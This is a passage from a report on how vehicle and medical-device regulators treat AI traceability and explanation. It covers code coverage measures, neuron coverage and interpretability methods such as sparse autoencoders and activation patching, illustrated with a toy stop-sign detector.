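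The early version of the guidance also covers "system descriptions", which would probably include an account of the system's parts. For example, under the older UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, the manufacturer lists the system's units, outlines what each one does and shows the signals that connect them, and may use a labelled block diagram. Like the diagram that the FDA suggests, this kind of description suits a car with a separate sign detector better than one in which a single network does everything.

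Drafters of the new rules also discussed AI and traceability. In December 2025, the trade associations of vehicle makers (OICA) and European suppliers (CLEPA) submitted a paper, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, to clarify the draft's "statement on use of artificial intelligence". A Canadian paper from November dealt with verifying the traceability of safety claims.

In September 2026, the UK pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. It asked whether the forum should align the two, simplify the assessment section or remove it. Until the forum decides, assessors will presumably have to work out for themselves how to check some requirements. They can compare interpretations at a new workshop on implementation, which first met in October.

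The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency also examined whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. This would avoid repeated assessments when several cars use the same system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drawbacks they list include unclear legal responsibility and the possibility that a company withholds information. If a supplier withholds the parameters of a network it trained, the carmaker cannot study the network's parts and may have little to tell an assessor who asks about them.

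### Why the forum set up a group on AI

In 2022, France called transparency the basis for trust in AI and stressed the importance of being able to check that AI systems work properly, according to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In 2024, the forum adopted general recommendations, including one in UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) that software updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes.

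In March 2025, the UK and Germany proposed a working group. They noted in UNECE's *AI* (2025) that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions. They said that approval authorities, and the technical services that examine vehicles for them, "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop these features. They added that the general AI laws some regions were developing might not suit the automotive sector.

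The gap they described was about how AI is developed. An assessor with a good frame of reference would know what to ask about training data, testing and changes to the model, but would not necessarily learn how the network reaches its outputs. The group's job was to review existing standards and research, write guidance on best practice, and consider whether further work was needed. The EU supported the group on the understanding that its results would not prejudge whether regulatory requirements were needed. A year later, Sweden's representative still saw a need to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess the use of AI.

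The group has not finished its reference document, and in UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) it asked for an extension to deliver it by June 2027. The first consolidated draft, UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sorts risks by stage of the AI system's life cycle. It lists black-box behaviour and lack of robustness among the risks of the model and its training. For each risk, it gives manufacturers example practices from standards, research and regulations.

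FDA's draft guidance treats opacity largely as a problem for users and testers, while the UN draft treats it as a problem for developers. The UN draft therefore leaves more room for explanations of what the network's parts do, since these would be one natural way to make a model less opaque. A manufacturer might also respond with more testing or a separate safety monitor that can overrule the network, either of which could reduce the danger without making the network easier to understand.

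The June version, UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists insufficient documentation and traceability as one of seven risks that apply over the whole life of a system, along with weak governance and process drift. It draws on existing standards, such as ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, for practices to control risks.

One proposed amendment would add nine data properties from another standard, ISO/PAS 8800. They include traceability and verifiability, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Traceability here means knowing where a dataset came from and what happened to it. An engineer could know this for every training image and still not know which part of the network detects a stop sign.

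Two other proposals come closer to requiring explanation. The first defines human oversight as people's ability to monitor, understand, intervene in and override outputs that affect safety, but understanding an output is less demanding than understanding the computation behind it. The second would match the depth of risk management to the application's risk. An assessor could use it to justify closer study of a network that steers the vehicle than of one that warns a tired driver.

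### The Dutch proposal

In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested to the working group that authorities regulate AI through organisational processes instead of technical requirements. Each manufacturer would run an "AI Management System" alongside its existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The new system would cover data, model development, verification and validation, change control and monitoring in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would remove the need for product-specific AI tests and for re-approval of model updates.

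Auditing a company's procedures makes practical sense because engineers change their models often, regulators write tests slowly, and one audit could cover many models. But a company can follow sound procedures and still train a sign detector that relies on the sign's pole. The audit would help only if the procedures required someone to check for that kind of fault.

A manufacturer could include interpretability work in those procedures. The auditor would then check that the work took place and that someone acted on the results, but probably would not judge whether the explanation accurately described the network. Explanations of the network's internals would therefore be admissible, but their weight as evidence would remain unsettled.

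Avoiding re-approval also fits poorly with the working group's own text, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Under that text, a retrained system is a new version and needs validation, verification and assessment again.

### When one model does the whole driving task

Most of these rules are easiest to apply to a car with designed modules, which an assessor can check one at a time. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model does the whole driving task, from perception to decisions, so there may be no separate detector to check.

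Japan submitted a paper on such systems to the UN working group on automated driving in October 2026. The paper acknowledges that they can respond flexibly to traffic and that they cost less to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its concerns about their black-box nature are limited visibility into how they make decisions, problems with reproducibility, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident.

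Explaining a network's internals would address some of these concerns more than others, and it would address limited visibility directly. If researchers could find a part of the network that represents stop signs and show that braking depends on it, the assessor would regain something like the separate detector. But because researchers would have found this module rather than designed it, there would be no specification to check it against and no guarantee that all the relevant information passes through it.

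A module-level explanation would help less with reproducibility. A trained network with fixed parameters generally gives the same output for the same input, so the hard part is probably recreating the input. Slightly different sunlight on a camera might change the manoeuvre. Good recordings of the sensor input may therefore help more than an explanation of the network.

A manufacturer could also train the model to produce an extra output, such as a display of the signs and pedestrians it has detected. Although this would resemble the output of a designed module, the part of the network that produces the display may not be the part that drives the car. The car could display a stop sign and still fail to stop. An assessor would need evidence that the display and the driving decisions depend on the same information.

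Japan does not propose a requirement for explanations yet. Its paper sets out three steps:

1. Identify the key issues that end-to-end driving raises.
2. Discuss and organise those issues, including possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems.
3. Consider concrete amendments to the rules on the basis of the conclusions.

The working group is planning its next phase through 2028, so new wording may take some time. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), it is difficult to justify the safety of an end-to-end system by standards alone, because the technology lacks validated standards, policies and guidance. Manufacturers therefore have to build more of the safety argument themselves, and it could include an account of the network's internals.

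### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and its approach is close to the UN's. It requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to report specified in-use data. It also gives authorities criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks, and for assessing virtual test results.

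The EU can apply UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own legislation, according to the European Commission (2025). Regulation No. 185 could therefore become another route to approval in the EU.

The AI Act reaches vehicles only indirectly. It lists the EU's vehicle type-approval laws in Section B of Annex I, and for products under those laws most of the duties on high-risk systems do not apply directly. This includes the articles on technical documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. The Act instead obliges the Commission to take these requirements into account when it adopts new vehicle rules about AI that serves as a safety component. (The Commission proposed moving medical devices to this same part of the Act.)

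A carmaker therefore does not have to write the Annex IV file that a maker of medical software may need in 2028. The Commission could still add something like the requirement to document a system's "general logic" to a later version of the automated driving rules. But the phrase "taking into account" leaves the Commission a lot of freedom, and it could decide that the safety case is already enough.

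### The United States

Carmakers in the United States self-certify, so no assessor has to approve a safety case before a car goes on sale. GTR 26 would not change that by itself. When NHTSA requested comments on the draft in January 2026, it asked, among other things, whether the text might conflict with existing federal standards and how it might affect innovation.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a comment period on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep it open for a year while it releases draft chapters on individual topics. According to GlobalAutoRegs, potential chapters cover safety management systems, safety cases, verification and validation with advanced testing methods, and monitoring. None of the proposed titles includes AI or the explanation of models. A manufacturer could still put an account of a network's parts in a voluntary safety case,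 but would break no rule by omitting it.

### China

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, prescribes the car's behaviour in more detail. The government published it on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not need one within their operational design domain.

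If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the system must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it should at least stop in its own lane. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car turns on its hazard lights and lets the person intervene, and the system can start again only after the powertrain is restarted. Similar rules apply to a Level 4 car, which may also stop in a safe area.

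A tester can check much of this on a track by leaving the takeover request unanswered and watching what the car does. The more precisely a rule describes the right behaviour, the less an assessor needs an explanation to judge a given test. It is still uncertain whether the car would do the same in an untested situation. According to Xinhua, China's ministry also plans stronger requirements on user training and information to prevent misuse, so the explanation it has in mind is for drivers.

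### The vehicle demands side by side

This table sorts the vehicle requirements in the same way as the earlier table for medical devices. The last column shows how an account of a network's internals could be used under each requirement.

| Demand | Origin and force | Kind | Possible use of an account of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an audited safety management system | UN Regulation No. 185, not yet in force; GTR 26, through national law | Traceability of decisions and responsibilities | One procedure among many, if the maker adopts it |
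| Match a competent and careful human driver | Same | Validation | Explaining a failure; unnecessary for the comparison |
| Present a safety case | Same | Validation and traceability | Evidence for a particular claim |
| Test in simulation, on a track and on the road | Same | Validation | Suggesting cases to test |
| Monitor, record and report after sale | Same | Validation | Helping to interpret an incident |
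| Describe the system | UN draft guidance; adds no obligations | Explanation | Most natural for designed modules |
| Manage the risk of black-box behaviour | UN AI group's draft; illustrative practices | Explanation | One way to reduce the risk |
| Document AI development and keep it traceable | Same | Traceability | Linking a function to part of a network |
| Run an AI management system | Dutch proposal; no force | Traceability | Only if the maker's procedures include it |
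| Meet requirements specific to end-to-end systems | Japan's proposal; no requirements drafted | Undecided | Possibly greater visibility into decisions |
| Cover scenarios, hazards and risks in a safety concept | EU Regulation 2022/1426; binding | Validation and traceability | Supporting evidence |
| Document logic and allow oversight | AI Act; only through later vehicle rules | Explanation | Depends on what the Commission adopts |
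| Certify compliance with federal standards | US law; binding, without advance approval | Validation | Mainly in a later investigation |
| Follow guidance on safety cases and testing | NHTSA; voluntary, in preparation | Validation and traceability | Optional evidence |
| Carry out prescribed minimum risk manoeuvres | China's GB 44721:2026; binding for new types from July 2027 | Validation | Judging behaviour in untested situations |

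## Tracing a requirement to a part of a network

The medical and vehicle rules both call for traceability, but neither specifies how to trace anything inside a trained network. In ordinary safety software, manufacturers link a hazard to a few lines of code and a test, following IEC 62304 for medical software and Part 6 of ISO 26262 for vehicle software.

### From a hazard to a test

IEC 62304 divides a program into software items. The smallest items, which the manufacturer does not divide further, are called software units. The standard also classifies software by the worst harm a failure could cause. Class A software cannot injure anyone, Class B could cause a minor injury, and Class C could cause death or serious injury.

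Take a stroke-flagging program in Class C. The following trace is invented, but its steps follow the clauses in OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents*:

1. **Hazard:** a metal clip in the patient's head causes streaks in the scan. The program mistakes a streak for an open artery and sends no alert.
2. **Requirement:** the program must recognise metal in a scan and report the scan as unusable.
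3. **Item:** the engineers assign this requirement to the part of the program that checks image quality.
4. **Unit:** within that part, one function counts the points brighter than a fixed limit, because metal looks brighter than bone or dye.
5. **Test:** an engineer gives the function images just below and just above the limit, then runs the whole program on real scans with clips.

Classes B and C require documented traceability, division into units and unit verification. Class C also requires a detailed design for every unit and interface, and requires engineers to identify the items they must keep separate to control risk.

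The automotive chain is much the same. Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software safety requirements, architecture, unit design and verification, integration, and tests of the finished software (ISO, 2018). The standard grades risk by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding.

Suppose the hazard is that a car runs a stop sign. The engineers require the car to brake if the camera detects a stop sign or the digital map lists one. They assign this requirement to the item that decides when to brake, and a programmer writes a unit containing the decision "camera or map".

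### What coverage is for

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. Its simplest form, statement coverage, counts the statements that ran at least once. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, checks that each decision came out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires evidence that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

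Three tests achieve MC/DC for the braking decision:

| Test | Camera reports a sign | Map lists a sign | Car should brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No |

Only the camera differs between tests 1 and 3, and the outcome changes, so the camera matters independently of the map. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the map. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", a test with both conditions true and another with both false would still pass, but test 1 would expose the mistake.

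A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, according to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which was written for aviation software. Testing every combination takes 2ⁿ tests, so a decision with ten conditions would need 1,024 rather than a minimum of 11.

ISO 26262 recommends stricter measures as the risk rises. According to Qt, a maker of testing tools, the standard highly recommends statement coverage at ASIL A and B, and branch coverage from ASIL B upwards. Synopsys, another toolmaker, reports that the standard highly recommends MC/DC for individual units at ASIL D.

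Engineers write tests to check the requirements, not to raise these percentages. They run the tests and then look at which code never ran. They may have forgotten a test or left a requirement unwritten, or the code may do something nobody asked for. Hayhurst and colleagues stress this last possibility because tests based on requirements may never run code that has no link to a requirement, and such code could affect safety.

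For example, a programmer might add a line that stops the car from braking below 10 km/h, for a demonstration in a car park, and forget to remove it. The line implements no requirement, so perhaps no test runs it. A coverage report would then mark it as unexecuted, and a colleague could read and delete it. So traceability links each requirement to code and a test, and also links each piece of code back to a requirement.

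### Where the chain stops

The program that runs a trained sign detector mostly multiplies and adds numbers, in nearly the same way for every image, so a single photograph of a blank wall could execute almost all of its code. An engineer could truthfully report statement coverage close to 100% and know nothing about what the network had learned, because that is stored in the trained weights, which a coverage tool treats as data.

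Engineers trace requirements to the component as a whole and to its training data. If a detector has to find signs half covered in snow, they can trace this requirement to snowy pictures in the training set and to separate snowy pictures in the test set, but they cannot say which weights meet it.

Innolitics' *IEC 62304 Audit Report* notes that the manufacturer defines how finely to divide its software, so IEC 62304 does not seem to forbid declaring an entire network a single unit. In Class C, the manufacturer would then need a detailed design for that unit. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, finds this requirement puzzling even for ordinary software, because a design describes how something divides into parts and a unit is what the manufacturer has chosen not to divide. For a network, the natural choice would be to describe the architecture and training procedure, much like the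 description the FDA wants.

New editions of the standards may not settle the matter soon. The Johner Institute says the second edition of IEC 62304 may not appear until 2029, and IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that the working draft covers AI only in an annex, which adds no mandatory requirements. The third edition of ISO 26262 is due in 2028. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) said the new edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning, but Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) still lists machine learning validation among the gaps for the committees to fill.

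Losing the ability to trace upward matters more. A detector that relies on the pole under the sign has an unintended function, like the forgotten line from the car park, but no line of code corresponds to it, so it won't appear in a coverage report.

### Neuron coverage

Researchers tried to fill this gap by counting neurons instead of statements. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates:

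neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

The tester chooses the threshold *t*, usually after scaling each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six neurons. At a threshold of 0, four count as active, so coverage is 67%. At 0.75, only one does, and coverage falls to 17% although neither the network nor the test has changed.

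Early results differed on how hard it is to achieve high neuron coverage. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%, and adds that errors in unusual cases remained after full coverage. Differences in networks and thresholds could explain the gap, but they also make it hard for an assessor to set a pass mark.

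Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage gives better tests. They used eight networks, two of which predict steering angles from road images. They modified two algorithms that make adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, to also activate more neurons. With these they generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images, then compared coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. The correlation was strongly positive in only 2 of 64 results and negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, since coverage and naturalness were negatively correlated in 44 of 64 results.

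Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, generated inputs that reached different levels of coverage, retrained networks on them, and measured the networks' accuracy under attack. Quality did not rise steadily with coverage. Networks retrained on coverage-guided inputs resisted those inputs but not attacks that used the network's gradients, and networks retrained on gradient-based attacks resisted those attacks but not coverage-guided inputs.

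These studies count adversarial examples as faults, but a sign detector is more likely to encounter snow than an attack. Finding faults may also be the wrong way to judge a coverage measure. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that a test set made only of unusual cases could find many faults and still cover little. The link between coverage and fault-finding is disputed even for ordinary code. Yan and colleagues treat it as well supported, while Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a study that found little correlation between code coverage and defects found.

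So I don't think the weak correlations are the decisive objection.

An engineer who finds a line of code that never ran can read it and ask which requirement it serves, but a neuron that never activated has no comparable content to read. Yan and colleagues explain that running a new statement is a discrete event that exercises new functionality, whereas activating a neuron may have no such meaning. The network may encode what it has learned in the pattern across many neurons.

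### What followed

Later measures are finer. Some divide each neuron's range into sections and count the sections that the tests reach. Others adapt MC/DC. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one of these, sign-sign coverage, which checks whether a change in the sign of one neuron's output independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports several such measures. But engineers have not given a condition like "neuron 212 is positive" a meaning, as they have with "the camera reports a sign".

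Kim and colleagues reviewed a 2023 measure called NLC, which uses the spread of the neurons' outputs instead of thresholds. In their example, two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so more testing gives less coverage. NLC's inventors had proposed counting only tests that raise the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues measured drops of up to 10.42% from reordering alone. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop. Kim and colleagues attribute the difficulty to networks having no discrete units that a test could cover.

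A better formula might not solve the most important safety problem. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) warns that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If every stop sign in both sets is on a pole, the tests will activate the neurons that respond to poles, and coverage will look good.

In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) came closer to measuring test coverage by function. They estimated how important each part of a network is to its behaviour and used those estimates to judge how varied a test set is. An engineer still cannot learn what a part does from its importance, and interpretability researchers hope to supply that information.

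### Could discovered modules restore the chain?

Suppose researchers find a group of neurons in the sign detector that responds to the eight-sided shape of a stop sign. An engineer might then link this group to the requirement to find stop signs, as she would link a unit of code. For the link to hold, the group would have to be stable, have a stated function, be linked exclusively to that requirement and have its own test. Each condition is harder to meet when the same neurons serve several functions.

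A unit of code keeps its name and boundaries until somebody edits it, whereas a discovered module's boundaries depend on which behaviour researchers were studying when they drew them. If they had studied red objects instead of eight-sided ones, they might have identified a different group that shares half its neurons with this one. The engineer would need to show that the same group produces the behaviour by day and by night, and that it still exists after retraining.

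The stated function has to be complete as well as true. "Responds to eight-sided shapes" may be correct for a group that also responds to brake lights. An invented example with two neurons shows the difficulty. Let *s* be the strength of a stop sign in the image and *b* the strength of a brake light:

- neuron 1 = 0.8*s* + 0.6*b*
- neuron 2 = 0.6*s* − 0.8*b*

A stop sign of strength 1 gives neuron 1 an output of 0.8, but so does a brake light of strength 1.33 with no stop sign. The engineer therefore can't trace the requirement to either neuron alone. However, 0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2 equals *s* exactly, so the engineer could link the requirement to this combination, which interpretability researchers would call a feature. This works because there are as many neurons as properties. If the same two neurons also tracked a third property, no weighted sums of their outputs could recover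 all three exactly.

An exclusive link can tie one part to several requirements. Ordinary programs share code, and a function that calculates distances may serve ten requirements, all listed in the trace. The engineer needs to know that the part does nothing beyond its listed requirements and that the network has no unlisted way of meeting them. For example, a stop-sign detector could contain a group of neurons that responds to eight-sided shapes and still find most signs by their poles. Shared neurons also make it hard to separate functions, which Class C software may require, because a change that improves the response to brake lights may alter the response to stop signs.

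A test of a code unit compares its output with a specification written beforehand. For a discovered module, researchers write the description after watching the module work, so a test on similar images partly checks the description against the observations it came from. Testing with new kinds of images and with ablation is a stronger check. The engineer can also write the requirement first, for example that detection must not depend on the pole, then look for a feature that tracks poles and remove it to see whether detections change.

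Discovered modules could therefore restore some downward links, by showing where and how a network meets a particular requirement. Restoring the upward links would require explaining nearly everything in the network. An engineer whose tests cover 90% of a program's statements can read the remaining lines one by one. Even if researchers could explain 90% of a detector's behaviour, she would have no comparable way to read the rest, and the reliance on poles may lie there.

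### Pipelines and end-to-end models

A pipeline of designed modules avoids part of this problem because engineers can attach requirements to the interfaces they create between modules. In a car, a detector might pass a list of signs and distances to a planner, which passes a braking request to the controller. Each module has its own requirements and tests. Engineers can trace a requirement to each interface, but still not to a part inside a network.

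Suppose such a car fails to stop on 12 of 10,000 test approaches to a stop sign. The recorded signals show that the detector missed the sign 9 times and that the planner did not respond to a detected sign 3 times. The engineers know which requirement each failure broke and can retrain the detector and correct the planner separately, but they do not know why the detector missed those nine signs.

With a single end-to-end model, all 12 failures belong to one item. Its requirements concern what the car does, and its only interfaces are the sensors and the driving commands. This is one reason it is hard to find the root cause of an accident, a difficulty Japan raised at the UN. A discovered module would be more valuable here than in a pipeline, since it might distinguish failures to detect something from failures to act on it.

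## Producing an account of what the parts of a network do

When a car driven by an end-to-end network runs a stop sign, an engineer needs an account of what the network's parts do to tell whether it failed to detect the sign or failed to act on it. Producing that account takes six steps: choose the behaviour to explain, choose the unit of analysis, decompose the network, assign functions to the parts, test those functions by intervention, and write the account. Researchers often repeat the middle steps, because a failed test may mean they divided the network in the wrong place.

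### Choosing a behaviour

An investigation needs a set of inputs and something to measure, such as the stop-sign score on daylight images with one sign, because "how the detector works" is too broad to investigate. Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect are especially useful, since an engineer can compare what happens inside the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) made such pairs for a driving model by using an image-editing model to add a stop sign to a camera image, while keeping the car's past motion and intended route the same.

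A toy sign detector makes the later steps easier to follow. It has two features, red and octagon, which equal 1 if the image has the property and 0 if it doesn't:

score = 2 × red + 3 × octagon − 4

The detector reports a stop sign when the score is above zero. A stop sign scores +1 and a red bus scores −2.

### Choosing a unit and a place to look

Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, the parts of a transformer network that determine which input positions to draw information from, mix unrelated properties, as single neurons do. Researchers therefore usually look for features that are spread over many neurons.

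Researchers also have to choose which layer to analyse. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied driving models that score many possible paths and pick the best. They chose the layer just before the scoring, because the network has combined all its inputs by then and the scores depend directly on that layer. Analysing only that layer keeps the work manageable. The resulting account can connect "car ahead" to a low score for a path, but it can't explain how the network recognised the car from the pixels.

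### Sparse dictionaries

For each input, the neurons of a layer produce a list of numbers, called an activation. A sparse dictionary describes the activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *z* is the strength of that direction for this input. Most strengths are zero. The list usually contains more directions than the layer has neurons, so it can hold more features than the layer could represent with one feature per neuron.

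A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns such a dictionary. Its encoder computes the strengths, z = max(0, W_enc x), and its decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec z. Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, trained one on a mammography model by minimising

loss = ‖W_dec z − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which penalizes using many directions at once. Other SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths.

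Take the earlier pair of neurons that mix stop signs and brake lights, with outputs of 0.8 and 0.6 for a stop sign of strength 1. If the SAE's directions were the neurons themselves, it would need strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, for a penalty of 1.4λ. If one direction were (0.8, 0.6), it would need a single strength of 1, for a penalty of λ. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favours the direction that stands for stop signs. (This assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer.)

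This objective doesn't depend on what the features mean, though, and it can hide the kind of shortcut a regulator would worry about. Suppose the network represents signs and poles in two perpendicular directions, and every stop sign in the data is on a pole. Two separate features would add a penalty of 2λ per image. One merged feature, pointing halfway between them, needs a strength of √2 and adds a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The SAE would therefore tend to learn "sign on a pole" as one feature, and a researcher might label it "stop sign".

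A small reconstruction error isn't enough either. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained SAEs on models that control robots. In one version, they averaged the activations over the 50 positions that encode a planned movement. The SAE captured over 95% of the variance, but when they put its reconstructions back into the model, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, so the small part that the SAE lost was evidently essential to the task.

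### Dividing the weights instead

An SAE divides a network's activity, whereas parameter decomposition divides its weights. It writes the full set of weights θ as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Training penalises any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights, any change in the output when only the few components most relevant to an input are active, and complexity within each component. In the toy detector, the weights (2, 3) would split into the components (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the detector would use only the first for an image of a red bus.

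This idea is attractive for traceability because an engineer could in principle point to the weights that meet a requirement. But researchers developed the method on toy networks, and in its simplest form each component is as large as the whole network, so storing a hundred components takes a hundred times as much memory as storing the network.

Engineers can also make the network easier to divide from the start. In weight-sparse training, they minimise the usual error on the task but limit how many weights can differ from zero. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs normally has a million connections. If training keeps 1% of them, each output depends on about ten inputs, few enough for a person to read through. A circuit, meaning a set of connected parts that carries out one task, then tends to be small. Barez and colleagues class this as a method for interpretability by design. The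 manufacturer has to sell the sparse network itself, which may perform worse than an ordinary one of the same size. It also cannot apply the method to a finished product.

### Assigning functions

Once researchers have a list of features, they usually look first at the images that activate each one most. Motzkus and Bernhard found several features that respond to a car ahead and differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. They also traced features back to regions of the camera image, and removed inputs to see which features changed. In one model, removing the rear camera changed no features, which suggests that the network had not learned to use it.

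Researchers can automate some of the labelling. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on two image models, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. A third model described 100 features from each image model. A separate copy of it then picked the right description out of five for 70 features of one image model and 83 of the other, where guessing would average 20. No clinician checked the descriptions. The images showed normal anatomy, so the study can't show whether the method would find a feature for a tumour.

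A good label describes what activates a feature, but the network may not use that feature. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that in image models, the examples that activate a feature most strongly can look coherent even if the feature has no influence on the output.

### Testing by intervention

In the toy detector, an engineer can test both features by ablation, setting each to zero in turn:

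| Intervention on a stop-sign image | Red | Octagon | Score | Stop sign reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | +1 | Yes |
| Ablate red | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |
| Ablate octagon | 1 | 0 | −2 | No |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | −4 | No |

Removing red lowers the score by 2 and removing octagon lowers it by 3. Removing both lowers it by 5, so the two contributions add together.

The result depends on what the engineer measures. If she records only whether the detector reports a sign, the two features look equally important. The result also depends on the replacement value. The rest of the network may never normally receive a zero, so researchers often substitute the average. Suppose 60% of the images in the test set contain red. Replacing red with its average of 0.6 gives a score of 1.2 + 3 − 4 = +0.2, and the detector still reports a stop sign. The engineer could wrongly conclude that the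 detector doesn't need red. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the measure and the reference data as choices that researchers often leave unstated, so an account should state all three.

Activation patching copies a value from one input's run into another's. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the idea behind it as treating the network's parts as links in a causal chain from input to output. If *f* is the output and *z′ᵢ* is the value of part *i* on the other input, then

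effect of part i = f(z with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ) − f(z)

Copying octagon from the stop-sign image into the run on the red bus raises the score from −2 to +1, an effect of 3. Copying red has no effect because the bus is red too, so the engineer would need another image, such as a blue octagon, to find red's contribution.

Running the network again for every part takes too long when there are thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying how sensitive the output is to each part by how far that part is from its baseline:

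estimated effect = (∂f/∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − baseline)

With a baseline of zero, this gives 2 × 1 = 2 for red and 3 × 1 = 3 for octagon. The estimate is exact here because the score is a weighted sum, but in a real network it is approximate. Motzkus and Bernhard used the estimate to shortlist features, then patched those features individually.

Researchers also steer a network by increasing a feature to see whether the behaviour appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary on the tested inputs, and steering as evidence that it can be sufficient in a given context. In the toy detector, raising the octagon feature to 1.5 on a blue octagon gives a score of +0.5 and a false report. That result matters only if the network ever produces such a value without intervention.

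### Attribution graphs

So far, the engineer has measured how single parts affect the output. An attribution graph also connects the parts to one another. *Circuit Tracing* introduces the method for language models. Its developers first build a replacement model, in which a more interpretable component, called a transcoder, takes over from the multi-layer perceptrons. These are the layers that process information at one position in the text. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output *y* from that layer's input instead of rebuilding the input:

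loss = ‖W_dec z − y‖² + penalty for using many features

In the cross-layer version, a feature found in one layer can also contribute directly to later layers, which shortens the chains a person has to follow.

Each graph covers one input. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, a program for making these graphs, a graph shows the direct effect of every active feature and every piece of the input on each other feature and on the output. It also contains error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. For a stop sign, the toy detector's graph would have an arrow of 2 from red to the score and one of 3 from octagon to the score. Adding the constant −4 gives a score of +1.

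Large error nodes mean that much of the computation is still unexplained. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps. The original graphs also did not explain why attention heads attended where they did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain this. A maker of medical or driving software would have to train transcoders for its own network before drawing such a graph.

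### Writing the account

For the toy detector, the evidence supports an account like this:

- **Behaviour:** the detector reports a stop sign when its score is above zero.
- **Parts:** a red feature adds 2 to the score, an octagon feature adds 3, and a constant subtracts 4.
- **Mechanism:** the detector needs both features. Red alone gives −2 and octagon alone gives −1.
- **Evidence:** ablation to zero, measured on the score, for an image with both features.
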